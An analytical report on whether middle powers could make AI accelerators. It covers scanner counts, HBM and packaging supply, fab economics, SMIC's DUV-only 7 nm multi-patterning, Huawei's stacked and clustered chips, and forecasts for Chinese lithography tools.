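Lithography machines, or scanners, are the hardest tools to replace, so it helps to know how many a fab would use. The number is

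scanners = wafers per month × exposures per wafer ÷ (wafers per hour × share of time productive × 720)

where 720 is the number of hours in a 30-day month. "Wafers per hour" means single exposures, so a wafer that passes through the scanner fifty times counts fifty times.

The table compares a leading immersion DUV scanner with a slower one that represents an early home-made machine. All the machine inputs are assumptions: each wafer needs 50 immersion exposures, the leading scanner handles 300 wafers an hour and is productive 80% of the time, and the slower one handles 100 an hour and is productive half the time. On these assumptions, the leading scanner completes 172,800 exposures a month and the slower one completes 36,000.

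| Output | Wafers per month | Leading tool | Slower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt of accelerators a year, 0.1 defects per cm² | 2,900 | 1 | 4 |
| One gigawatt a year, 0.3 defects per cm² | 14,200 | 5 | 20 |
| A typical leading-edge fab | 20,000 | 6 | 28 |

The operator of a real fab would want more than one scanner even in the easiest case, so that one breakdown wouldn't stop production. The fab would also need less precise scanners for the coarser layers and, on the newest processes, EUV machines for the finest. Multi-patterning requires still more scanners because each extra exposure takes scanner time.

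Still, a middle power needs to secure only a handful of machines. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, so even a whole fab's worth of leading tools would be a small part of one year's production. But a supplier's government can easily track so few machines and refuse a licence for them. The table also suggests that slow machines can substitute for fast ones if they print accurately and a country can make enough of them. Slowness and poor yield multiply each other's effect on the number of machines needed, which is why the count for the same gigawatt runs from 1 to 20.

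### Memory and packaging

The dies-per-wafer formula also gives the amount of packaging a gigawatt needs. Two 800 mm² dies and eight HBM stacks, each 11 mm on a side, cover at least 2,570 mm² of interposer, the slice of silicon beneath them. About 14 interposers fit on a wafer, so packaging 500,000 accelerators takes about 35,000 wafers, slightly more than making the processors takes at good yield.

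The memory is a larger purchase. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, so 500,000 comparable accelerators would use 144 million GB. At $15 per GB, which Epoch AI considers a very conservative price, that would cost about $2.2 billion. The next table compares all three inputs with Epoch AI's estimates of supply in 2025.

| Input for one gigawatt | Quantity | World supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
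| Processor wafers, 0.1 defects per cm² | 34,000 | 3.8 million | 0.9% |
| Packaging wafers | 35,000 | About 640,000 (TSMC's CoWoS) | 5% |
| HBM | $2.2 billion | $35 billion | 6% |

Even at 0.3 defects per cm², the processors would take only about 4% of the world's advanced wafers, less than the share for memory. The four largest American designers of AI chips already used about 90% of the HBM, so a single gigawatt would have taken over 60% of the remainder.

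The scarcest input has changed over time. Epoch AI estimates that the same four companies used 98% to 99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity around the turn of 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity quickly, and memory became the main limit. By 2026 processors were scarce too. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025 and that customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028. AI companies used to get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but that works less well now that AI takes a growing share of the lines.

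Memory makers cannot raise output quickly. According to CNAS, a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and manufacturers cut their investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. New fabs take two to four years to build. The chief executive of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

Huawei can get enough processors but not enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's Ascend accelerators need at most 20,000 of the 60,000 advanced wafers SMIC can make each month in 2026. Yet of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year, only about 240,000 will have Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

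The remaining 750,000 chips use slower memory, closer to the kind in phones, which moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the version with HBM. The slower chips are adequate for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte moved. They are worse at writing the answer, which requires repeatedly reading the model's parameters from memory. A middle power without HBM could also use slower memory, but its computer would be less useful.

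Buyers outside China still depend on the three established makers for HBM. CXMT and XMC are increasing production in China, but Chinese chip designers want more than the two can make. Building a memory plant for one country's accelerators would make little sense because, by Tom's Hardware's figures, a gigawatt of accelerators takes about 16,000 HBM wafers before losses, while a modern DRAM fab processes 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month.

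Packaging is more open to newcomers. TSMC dominates it, but ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States, Samsung and Intel also offer ways to join processors and memory. The wires on an interposer are far coarser than those on a processor, so an older fab can make them. Suppliers of packaging machines include Besi of the Netherlands, EV Group of Austria, SUSS MicroTec of Germany and Disco of Japan. Epoch AI finds that most machines for bonding, aligning and cutting stacked chips fall outside export controls even when the buyer is Chinese. The difficulty is achieving a high yield. Mature lines succeed 95% to 99% of the time, but a beginner would probably fail more often, and each failed package destroys the processors and memory inside it, which are the scarcest parts.

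### What a fab costs and how much it must sell

A leading-edge fab costs about $30 billion, but sources disagree on how much capacity that buys. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a 2 nm-generation fab at $25 billion to $35 billion and says such fabs typically process 20,000 wafers a month. Electrek gives about $28 billion for a fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month and says construction takes 38 months in the United States. Cost estimates for Terafab, a newcomer's project, vary even more. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports a planned cost of $16.8 billion, while Built In's *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $35 billion to $45 billion.

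A fab's main costs are fixed, so it pays its way only if it sells enough wafers:

break-even wafers per year = fixed cost per year ÷ (price per wafer − running cost per wafer)

Suppose the owner spreads $30 billion over ten years and pays no interest, which is generous, and materials, labour and power cost $5,000 per wafer, which is a guess. At $20,000 per wafer, Epoch AI's median price for 3 nm, the fab would break even at 200,000 wafers a year, or about 17,000 a month. If wafers from its newer process sold for $30,000 each, it would break even at 120,000 a year, or 10,000 a month. A fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month would therefore have to run between 50% and about 83% full to break even. With Electrek's larger capacity figure, the fab could break even on the same sales with most of the plant idle.

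Few states would buy that many accelerators. One of the largest national orders comes from the United Arab Emirates. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes a deal under which the United States would let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, along with plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. If each chip has two large dies, a year's imports would take as many wafers as the one-gigawatt example, or 34,000 at good yield. That is 17% to 29% of what the fab must sell to break even. At poor yield, the same order would use more of the fab's capacity but would not help it financially, because customers would get only a fifth as many working dies from each wafer.

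TSMC does not face this problem, because it makes chips for many kinds of customers. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably bought more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four large AI chip designers combined. Sales of phone and laptop chips helped pay for the fabs that make accelerators. A national fab would have to win such customers from TSMC or ask its government to cover the loss.

Building a much smaller fab would not solve the problem either, because cost falls more slowly than output. The UAE's order works out at under 3,000 wafers a month, but a production line needs at least one of every type of machine, and many would stand idle at that volume.

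A fab would not save a state much on its data centres either. The 1.1 GW New Carlisle data centre cost about $35 billion, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Epoch AI's data. The 34,000 processor wafers for a gigawatt of accelerators would cost about $600 million at $17,500 each, or 2% of the price of a comparable site. If a government could find a willing seller for the chips, it could buy most of a frontier data centre for the price of one leading-edge fab.

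## Making AI chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography

A fab can make AI chips without EUV machines. TSMC introduced its 7 nm process in 2018 using only immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, and SMIC in China now makes phone processors and AI accelerators in a similar way. SMIC's chips use more electricity than the best current ones, more of them come out defective, and a data centre needs many more of them. China accepts these drawbacks because its companies cannot freely buy anything better. Most middle powers can buy better chips, so the method is much less useful to them.

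### Printing lines finer than the scanner's limit

Engineers describe a set of parallel lines by its pitch, which is the width of one line plus one gap. The 36 nm limit of immersion DUV means a finest pitch of about 72 nm in a single exposure, and fabs usually stay closer to 80. SMIC's newest process has a pitch of 32 nm for its fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, worked out how SMIC makes them by cutting open a Huawei phone chip at SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory. The technique is self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), which turns each printed line into four:

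1. A scanner prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 128 nm. This is easy for immersion DUV.
2. A deposition machine coats the mandrels with a thin, even film. An etching machine then removes the film from the flat surfaces, which leaves a narrow wall, or spacer, on each side of every mandrel.
3. Another etch removes the mandrels but not the spacers. There are now two lines for each original one, at a pitch of 64 nm.
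4. The fab copies these lines into a second temporary layer and uses them as new mandrels. Repeating the coating and etching gives four lines for each original one, at a pitch of 32 nm.
5. Further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a break, and a last etch carves the pattern into the silicon.

One exposure sets the position of all four lines, so the scanner never has to fit one set of lines between another. Errors in the films matter instead. If every line and gap should be 16 nm wide, the mandrels must be 48 nm wide and the first film 16 nm thick. If that film is 1 nm too thick, the four gaps in each group are 17, 16, 17 and 14 nm wide. If the mandrels are 2 nm too wide, two gaps stay at 16 nm and the others become 18 and 14 nm.

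In a wiring layer, metal fills the gaps, so uneven gaps produce wires of uneven width. In the lowest wiring layer of SMIC's chip, which has a pitch of 32.5 nm, STEEL Team and colleagues measured wires that alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width. Narrower wires have more resistance and carry signals more slowly, so designers have to allow extra time for those signals.

The other way to get below the limit is to expose and etch the same layer repeatedly. The fab prints lines at a pitch of 128 nm, etches them, applies fresh resist and prints another set 32 nm to the side, until four sets of lines interleave. This takes four exposures instead of one, and the spacing depends on how well the scanner aligns the exposures. If two neighbouring sets are each 1.5 nm off in opposite directions, a 16 nm gap can shrink to 13 nm.

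Repeated exposure can produce almost any shape, whereas spacers produce only parallel lines. Fabs therefore use spacers for fins and the finest wires, and repeated exposure for cuts and for the connections between layers. Alignment still matters for the cuts because, with 16 nm gaps, the edge of a cut has a margin of only about 8 nm on each side before it damages a neighbouring fin. That margin has to cover errors in the cut's size, its position and the position of the fin.

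An EUV scanner can print a 32 nm pitch in one exposure. Without one, a fab needs more films, etches, cleanings and measurements to print the same pitch. If a process has 100 extra steps and each ruins 0.2% of the remaining dies, the extra steps together ruin about 18% of the dies.

### SMIC's 7 nm processes

SMIC calls its three generations of 7 nm technology N+1, N+2 and N+3. N+2 became widely known in 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a processor made on it, the Kirin 9000S, three years after losing access to TSMC. On this evidence, *Semiconductors*, an industry profile by the German China research institute MERICS, put SMIC about five years behind TSMC.

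SMIC makes Huawei's later Kirin 9030 with its N+3 process. STEEL Team and colleagues measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. Finer pitches account for only part of the gain in density. SMIC also uses two fins per transistor instead of the three or four in early designs, places electrical contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, and leaves less space between neighbouring circuits. These changes save area, but a transistor with fewer fins carries less current.

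TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, although some reports called it a 5 nm process. STEEL Team and colleagues think a further generation could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly equal to TSMC's 5 nm process. SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning on more wiring layers, with less room for error in each. Immersion DUV could therefore plausibly reach 5 nm density, but SMIC has not yet shown a chip that does.

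The gap in energy use is wider than the gap in density. STEEL Team and colleagues report that one of Apple's small, low-power processor cores does 20% more work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which is over five times the work per watt. Apple's cores are also better designed and made on a newer TSMC process, so the lack of EUV machines explains only part of the difference.

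### Yield, output and energy use

SMIC also makes the much larger dies of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Neither company publishes yields, and outside estimates vary widely. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an analysis of China's chip industry in the journal *American Affairs*, cites reports of fewer than ten working Ascend dies per wafer out of about sixty, and an analyst who assumes thirty. For a die of 665 mm², the size Huawei used in 2025, these yields imply about 0.3 and 0.1 defects per cm² under the yield formula given earlier. The plausible range is as wide as the one in the earlier wafer tables, and the lower defect density rests only on the analyst's assumption. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3dtested, expected N+3 to have significant yield problems because of its finely patterned wiring.

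Estimates of capacity differ less. *Innovation under Pressure* estimates that SMIC has enough ASML scanners to make about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000. The article projects that China's total will reach nearly 100,000 a month by the end of 2026 if new lines at Huawei and the foundry Hua Hong start on time. It also estimates an upper limit of three million AI chips a year, based on 100,000 wafers with thirty good dies each. But the projected capacity would produce that many wafers in about a month, so the limit would be far higher if SMIC made only AI chips.

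Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 is more useful. Each Ascend has two dies, so at SemiAnalysis's maximum of 20,000 wafers a month, Huawei would need about 12 good dies per wafer to meet the forecast. Its newer 400 mm² dies should give about 43 good dies per wafer even at 0.3 defects per cm², so the forecast could be right even if yields are poor. Some Ascends may contain dies that TSMC made for an intermediary, so a count of Ascends can overstate what SMIC has produced.

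Demand still exceeds supply. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's production as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Huawei acknowledged in September that it could not make enough chips, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

Performance per watt is best compared across whole data centres. Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia chips, has an estimated 2.5 times the performance per watt of Huawei's Horinger site. The estimates behind this figure could each be wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more, so the real ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 5. The ratio also depends on the mix of chips at each site, and Nvidia's newest generation should widen the gap until Huawei replaces its current generation.

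### Huawei's plan to stack its chips

In May 2026 Huawei announced a way around its lack of EUV. Its engineers try to shorten the time signals take to travel between transistors, as well as shrinking the transistors, an approach the company calls the Tau Scaling Law. Huawei's chip chief, He Tingbo, said it would make "1.4 nm" chips by 2031, three years after TSMC expects to. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put the existing gap at about five years.

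The main technique is LogicFolding, in which designers split a circuit between two dies and bond them face to face with tiny copper pads. A signal that would have crossed a wide die can then travel vertically to the other die. The shorter wire lets the circuit run faster or at a lower voltage.

The 1.4 nm label depends on how Huawei calculates transistor density. It adds up the transistors in all the layers and divides by the area of the package, so two stacked dies look almost twice as dense as one, even though SMIC has not printed finer features. STEEL Team and colleagues applied the same method to AMD's MI450X, an accelerator with stacked dies from TSMC, and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, compared with Huawei's target of 295 million in 2031.

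Huawei has at least put the technique into a product, the Kirin 9050 Pro. The chip went on sale in October in the Mate 90 Pro Max, the only one of the three main Mate 90 phones to have it (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). Huawei claims 55% more transistors per unit of area on the same process. It also claims that the fastest processor cores use 41% less power and the AI circuits 66% less (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

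A teardown by the video channel Geekerwan confirmed that the chip has two bonded dies. The upper die has most of the computing circuits and was apparently made on N+3, while the lower die has memory caches and connections and was apparently made on N+2 (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*). Each major block extends across both dies. Downing (2026) notes in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower die is mostly cache and connections, so it is unclear how much logic Huawei has stacked. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die, although Huawei's connections are much denser.

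The phone shows that Huawei can mass-produce bonded dies, but it is weak evidence that the company could do the same for accelerators. An accelerator gives off far more heat than a phone chip, and stacking makes heat harder to remove. Each stacked chip also needs two good dies and a successful bond, so the technique would not help a country that is short of wafers.

### Linking more and weaker chips

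Huawei's other answer is to connect large numbers of accelerators so closely that software can treat them as one machine. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Notebookcheck gives its peak speed as 8 exaFLOPS (8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) on 8-bit numbers, against 1.2 for the competing Nvidia system, a rack of 72 Rubin-generation modules with two large processor dies each. Matching Huawei's peak speed would take 6.7 of these racks.

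| For 8 exaFLOPS | Huawei Ascend 950 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8,192 | 480 |
| Peak speed of each, in petaFLOPS | 1 | 17 |
| Processor silicon | 6.6 m² | 0.8 m² |
| Time between failures, if each accelerator fails once in 50,000 hours | 6 hours | 104 hours |

The speeds are the makers' announced maximums from 2025, and real programs run slower on both machines. The silicon areas assume two 400 mm² dies per Ascend and two 800 mm² dies per Nvidia module, and the failure rate is illustrative. Huawei's machine is bigger, but it needs 17 times as many accelerators and over eight times as much silicon as Nvidia's to reach the same peak speed.

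Much of the extra effort goes into networking. Huawei's next system, due in 2027, reaches the same 8 exaFLOPS with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips. A conventional design would have needed 40,000 optical modules to carry data between them, or about ten per chip. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei replaced these with 5,500 larger optical units, saving over 550 kW. At 1.5 kW per accelerator, that could run about 370 of Nvidia's H100s.

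Programmers also have more work, because they have to divide a model among thousands of chips without leaving some idle while others finish. The system has to save its progress often enough that a failure does not waste hours of training. Most existing AI software runs on Nvidia's CUDA platform, so Huawei's customers must adapt it or write their own. Huawei counts 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). These obstacles are not prohibitive, since the Chinese companies Zhipu and China Telecom both said in January 2026 that they had trained advanced models entirely on Huawei hardware. Still, *Innovation under Pressure* did not expect Chinese developers to abandon Nvidia that year.

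The electricity bill is easier to estimate. At Horinger's efficiency, a data centre with the computing capacity of Colossus 2 would draw about 2.4 GW instead of 0.95 GW. The extra 13 terawatt-hours a year would cost $650 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and nearly $2 billion at 15 cents, which is tolerable for a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars. Finding another 1.5 GW of generating capacity and connecting it to the grid could be harder than paying for the electricity. China is well placed to do this. DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) cites a projection that China will have 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030.

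### What a middle power could copy

Middle powers with cheap and plentiful energy, such as the Gulf states and Canada, could accept inefficient chips most easily. Singapore, which has little land for power plants, and Japan, which imports most of its fuel, would find it much harder. But a state with enough electricity still needs the chips, and SMIC has two advantages in making them that are hard to reproduce.

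One is SMIC's stock of ASML scanners, which it bought before the controls or in models they did not cover. SMIC has not published how many it has. With the scanner formula and assumptions used earlier, 70,000 wafers a month would require about 20 leading immersion machines, or 40 if heavy multi-patterning doubled the exposures. A buyer without a licence would struggle to replace them. Chinese toolmakers planned to build only about five immersion machines in 2026, all for testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The same article notes that every advanced chip China makes depends on its ASML machines, so SMIC is also exposed to limits on servicing them.

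Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could meet this condition today. They have many immersion scanners, but they also have EUV machines and little reason to do without them. Germany, France, Israel and Singapore have fabs with immersion tools, mostly for older chips. Israel comes closest to SMIC's position, because Intel has made chips of a comparable class there with quadruple patterning and no EUV. But Intel, an American company, owns the plant and the process. Most other middle powers would start with almost nothing. They can apply for Dutch licences to buy immersion scanners, but a state on good enough terms to get dozens of scanners could probably get EUV machines too.

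SMIC's other advantage is a home market that American controls protect from foreign competition. Several Chinese chip designers cannot use TSMC because they are on the Entity List, so they have to compete for capacity at SMIC. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter it had record revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). These figures cover all of SMIC's chips, including many simple ones, but they show that it can readily sell what it makes.

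A fab without such protection has to compete with TSMC. GlobalFoundries, owned mainly by Abu Dhabi's state investment fund, had immersion scanners and many established customers, but it gave up its own 7 nm process in 2018 because it did not expect enough business to justify the cost. The European Union and India have large enough economies to create a protected market through purchasing rules or tariffs, but that would force their companies to use worse chips than they can buy abroad. Samsung, which designs phone processors, would be a natural customer in South Korea, but it already manufactures chips with EUV.

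The United Arab Emirates' deal covers 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. If these were all Rubin modules, a fab would have to make 8.5 million chips like the Ascend 950 each year to match their peak speed, more than five times Huawei's expected output for 2026. This would take about 180,000 wafers a year at 0.1 defects per cm², or nearly 400,000 at 0.3 defects per cm². A typical leading-edge fab processes 240,000 wafers a year.

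A smaller, more realistic aim for a middle power with an existing immersion fab would be to license a 7 nm process and make chips for running models, for networks and for sensitive government work, as insurance against losing its foreign supply. STEEL Team and colleagues argue that China's chips can matter strategically if they are good enough for these uses. Even at the worse defect density, making 100,000 accelerators a year would take fewer than 5,000 wafers. Together, the accelerators would have the peak speed of about 5,900 Rubin modules, enough to run models for a government but not to train a frontier model. The state would still have to obtain high-bandwidth memory.

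## Building the tools at home, and whether export controls hasten it

China has tried harder than any other country to build its own chipmaking tools, and its fabs now buy about a third of their tools from Chinese companies. Those companies do well in etching and deposition. In lithography, they have a few immersion scanners in testing and an EUV prototype that has not yet printed a chip. Export controls have brought them customers who used to buy American and Dutch machines, but analysts disagree about whether this gain outweighs the damage the controls do to China's chip production. Toolmakers in a middle power would have far fewer domestic fabs to sell to.

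### Chinese tools in Chinese fabs

China's localisation rate, the share of its tool purchases that goes to domestic makers, rose from about 10% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, exceeding the government's 30% target. Tom's Hardware takes these figures from China's semiconductor industry association. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), written for a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates Chinese companies' share of the world market, which the table shows beside these figures.

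| Type of tool | Chinese makers' share of Chinese purchases, 2025 | Chinese makers' share of the world market, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 40% | 10.2%, including cleaning |
| Deposition | Over 40% | 9.8% |
| Measurement | 25% | — |
| Lithography | 18% | 0.2% |
| Polishing | — | 12.6% |

The two figures for lithography cannot measure the same thing. If China accounted for a third of the world's spending on lithography, an 18% share of the Chinese market would be about 6% of the world market, thirty times the estimate in the table. Most of the 18% is machines for older processes and packaging, and the association may be counting machines instead of spending. The lower figure is the better guide for the scanners that print advanced chips.

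Growth in the other categories is easier to confirm from company accounts. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 27 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first three quarters of 2025, up from 6 billion yuan in all of 2020. AMEC, which specialises in etching, grew by more than 30% in 2025. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with reported links to Huawei, showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025. Since the end of 2025, the government has required fabs that add capacity to buy at least half the equipment from domestic makers.

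Localisation rates classify tools by the seller's nationality, so a Chinese etching machine with American valves and Japanese pumps still counts as Chinese. In March 2026, industry leaders including a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura and the memory maker YMTC called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

### Why scanners are harder to copy than etching machines

A fab can try out a new etching machine with little risk. Making a chip takes dozens of etching steps, so the fab can start the machine on an undemanding one, compare its results with the old machine's, and then move it to harder steps. Several foreign companies compete in etching and deposition, which has also spread the skills more widely than in lithography. A new scanner is harder to introduce because it has to line up its patterns with layers printed by other scanners, and it has to combine several parts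 that are each among the most precise of their kind.

The projection lens shrinks the pattern on the mask to a quarter of its size and must reproduce it across a field 26 mm wide with almost no distortion. In an immersion scanner, the lens contains more than twenty large elements of very pure glass or crystal. The maker must polish these elements and also needs instruments that can detect surface errors of less than a nanometre.

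The light source is a laser that emits at 193 nm in an extremely narrow band, because the lens cannot focus different wavelengths at the same point. The laser fires thousands of pulses a second and must keep them nearly identical for months, because variation in the pulses changes the width of the lines.

The stage carries the wafer under the lens. ASML's fastest immersion scanners process 330 wafers an hour, or one every 11 seconds. Each wafer has about 96 fields to expose, so the machine has just over a tenth of a second for each. In that time the stage must accelerate, cross the field at constant speed and turn around, while the mask moves in the opposite direction four times as fast.

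The alignment system measures marks on the wafer and corrects the position of the next layer. If the errors of lens, stage and alignment are independent, they combine roughly as

overlay error = √(lens² + stage² + alignment²)

If three independent sources of overlay error each contribute 0.8 nm, the total is 1.4 nm, which is good enough for multi-patterning. If one of them, the alignment error, rises to 3 nm, the total becomes 3.2 nm, and halving the other two reduces it only to 3.05 nm. An excellent lens therefore can't make up for a mediocre alignment system. In December 2025, China's long-established scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), won a government contract for a machine with a specified overlay of 15 nm, whereas SMIC's densest layers leave a margin of about 8 nm.

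ASML developed these parts with its suppliers. It has 5,100 of them, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and some, such as ZEISS, led their fields long before they worked on EUV. Many of China's suppliers grew out of university research groups and have little experience of commercial production.

A toolmaker also needs a fab that will run thousands of wafers through an unfinished machine, because many faults appear only in production. Chinese fabs long had no reason to do this for the Chinese toolmaker SMEE, because they could buy ASML's immersion scanners, which gave better yields from the first day. SMEE therefore had few chances to find the faults in its own scanners. AI Futures Project cites a Chinese chip executive who said in 2023 that no chipmaker had ever dared to run a domestic scanner in its fab.

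### China's immersion scanner

SMEE has pursued a domestic DUV scanner since it was founded in 2002. Its main success was in simpler machines that use 365 nm light from a mercury lamp, mostly for packaging. According to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, SMEE had about 4% of the world market for that type. AI Futures Project reports that in 2025 SMEE moved the packaging business into a new company, AMIES, and turned back to scanners for the main steps of chipmaking. Its most advanced listed product is a 193 nm machine without immersion, for chips of the 90 nm generation. Tom's Hardware says the machine is in mass production, but AI Futures Project finds no commercial sales. No fab is known to have used the immersion model that SMEE announced in 2023.

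A newer company, Yuliangsheng, made faster progress. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner in 2025. The machine resembles an ASML model from about 2008 and is designed for 28 nm chips, though multi-patterning might extend it to 7 nm. Yuliangsheng came out of SiCarrier. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, but *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei finances lithography suppliers and persuades fabs to try their machines. An analyst at the brokerage Bernstein told the newspaper that Huawei in effect manages the whole project, which needs thousands of vendors and customers to coordinate.

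A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, now leads production with engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to the technology publication The Information, whose figures Reuters repeated in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first machines. Reuters' source said that the scanner needed more testing and remained far from matching ASML's. Aishengna has not published the scanner's speed or overlay. At the end of October, Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, still judged the Chinese machines unready for production.

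By the earlier estimate, 20 slow home-made scanners are enough to make one gigawatt of accelerators a year even at poor yield, provided they can align 7 nm layers, which nobody has shown. Chiu counts 343 DUV machines in China's advanced fabs, and at 20 a year China would need 17 years to replace them.

The scanner also depends on foreign parts. Many critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output for 2026 to supply delays. The flagship machine's projection lenses are from ZEISS, according to the Financial Times report, although ZEISS says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Even a fully Chinese scanner would need imported chemicals for now, since Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the immersion photoresist market (James, 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). A new export restriction on lenses, components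 or resist could stop production of the scanner or make finished machines unusable.

### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The machine fills almost a whole factory floor. Its builders, who included former ASML engineers, used parts from older ASML machines and from second-hand markets. Huawei coordinates the wider programme, which employs more than 3,000 researchers. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them, earning bonuses when they succeed.

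The prototype produces EUV light, but no report describes it exposing a wafer. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project told Reuters 2030 was more realistic. Neither date refers to commercial production. ASML began shipping demonstration machines in 2006, but TSMC did not use EUV for its 5 nm chips until 2020.

Two other Chinese groups have published results on light sources. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has produced about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. Lin Nan, a former ASML researcher now at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, leads a team that converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into usable EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5%. Before other losses, producing 600 watts takes 17.5 kilowatts of laser power at 3.42% efficiency, compared with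 11 kilowatts at 5.5%. There is no evidence that the Shenzhen prototype uses either group's source.

A weaker light source slows a scanner, but output falls proportionally less than power because handling each wafer takes the same time. Suppose a scanner with a 600-watt light source needs 6 seconds to expose a wafer and 12 to load, align and move it, so that it processes 200 wafers an hour. At 100 watts, the exposure takes 36 seconds and output falls to 75 wafers an hour, which a government that cared little about cost could accept.

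Poor mirrors would do more harm, because the light is reflected eleven times before it reaches the wafer. A good EUV mirror reflects about 70% of the light, so roughly 2% arrives. If each mirror reflected 65%, less than 1% would arrive. Any error in a mirror's shape would also blur the pattern. The light source must also keep working even though the tin that emits the light gradually coats the nearest mirror. ASML and its customers needed years of trial production to make their machines run reliably, and the Chinese programme has not reported starting that stage.

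### When Chinese scanners might be ready

AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, bases two forecasts on ASML's history. One adds the time the whole industry needed to the year China began. The other matches China's latest machine to an old ASML model and adds the years ASML took to improve it. The table compares the results with other forecasts.

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
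| AI Futures Project, from the start of China's effort | 7 nm chips at commercial scale in 2032–2038 | 5 nm chips at commercial scale in 2038–2044 |
| AI Futures Project, from China's latest machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| UBS, a Swiss bank | Machines in volume production within two to five years | No viable alternative to ASML within a decade |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |

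These forecasts are more compatible than their dates suggest because they are for different milestones. UBS, as reported in TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, forecasts when Chinese companies will build many immersion scanners. AI Futures Project forecasts a harder step, when fabs will use those scanners to make 7 nm chips on a large scale. China could plausibly be building good 28 nm scanners around 2030 and still need several more years to make 7 nm chips with them. A group of Chinese academics and executives has proposed a similar sequence. Its proposed goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030 are steady 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line, both using only domestic tools.

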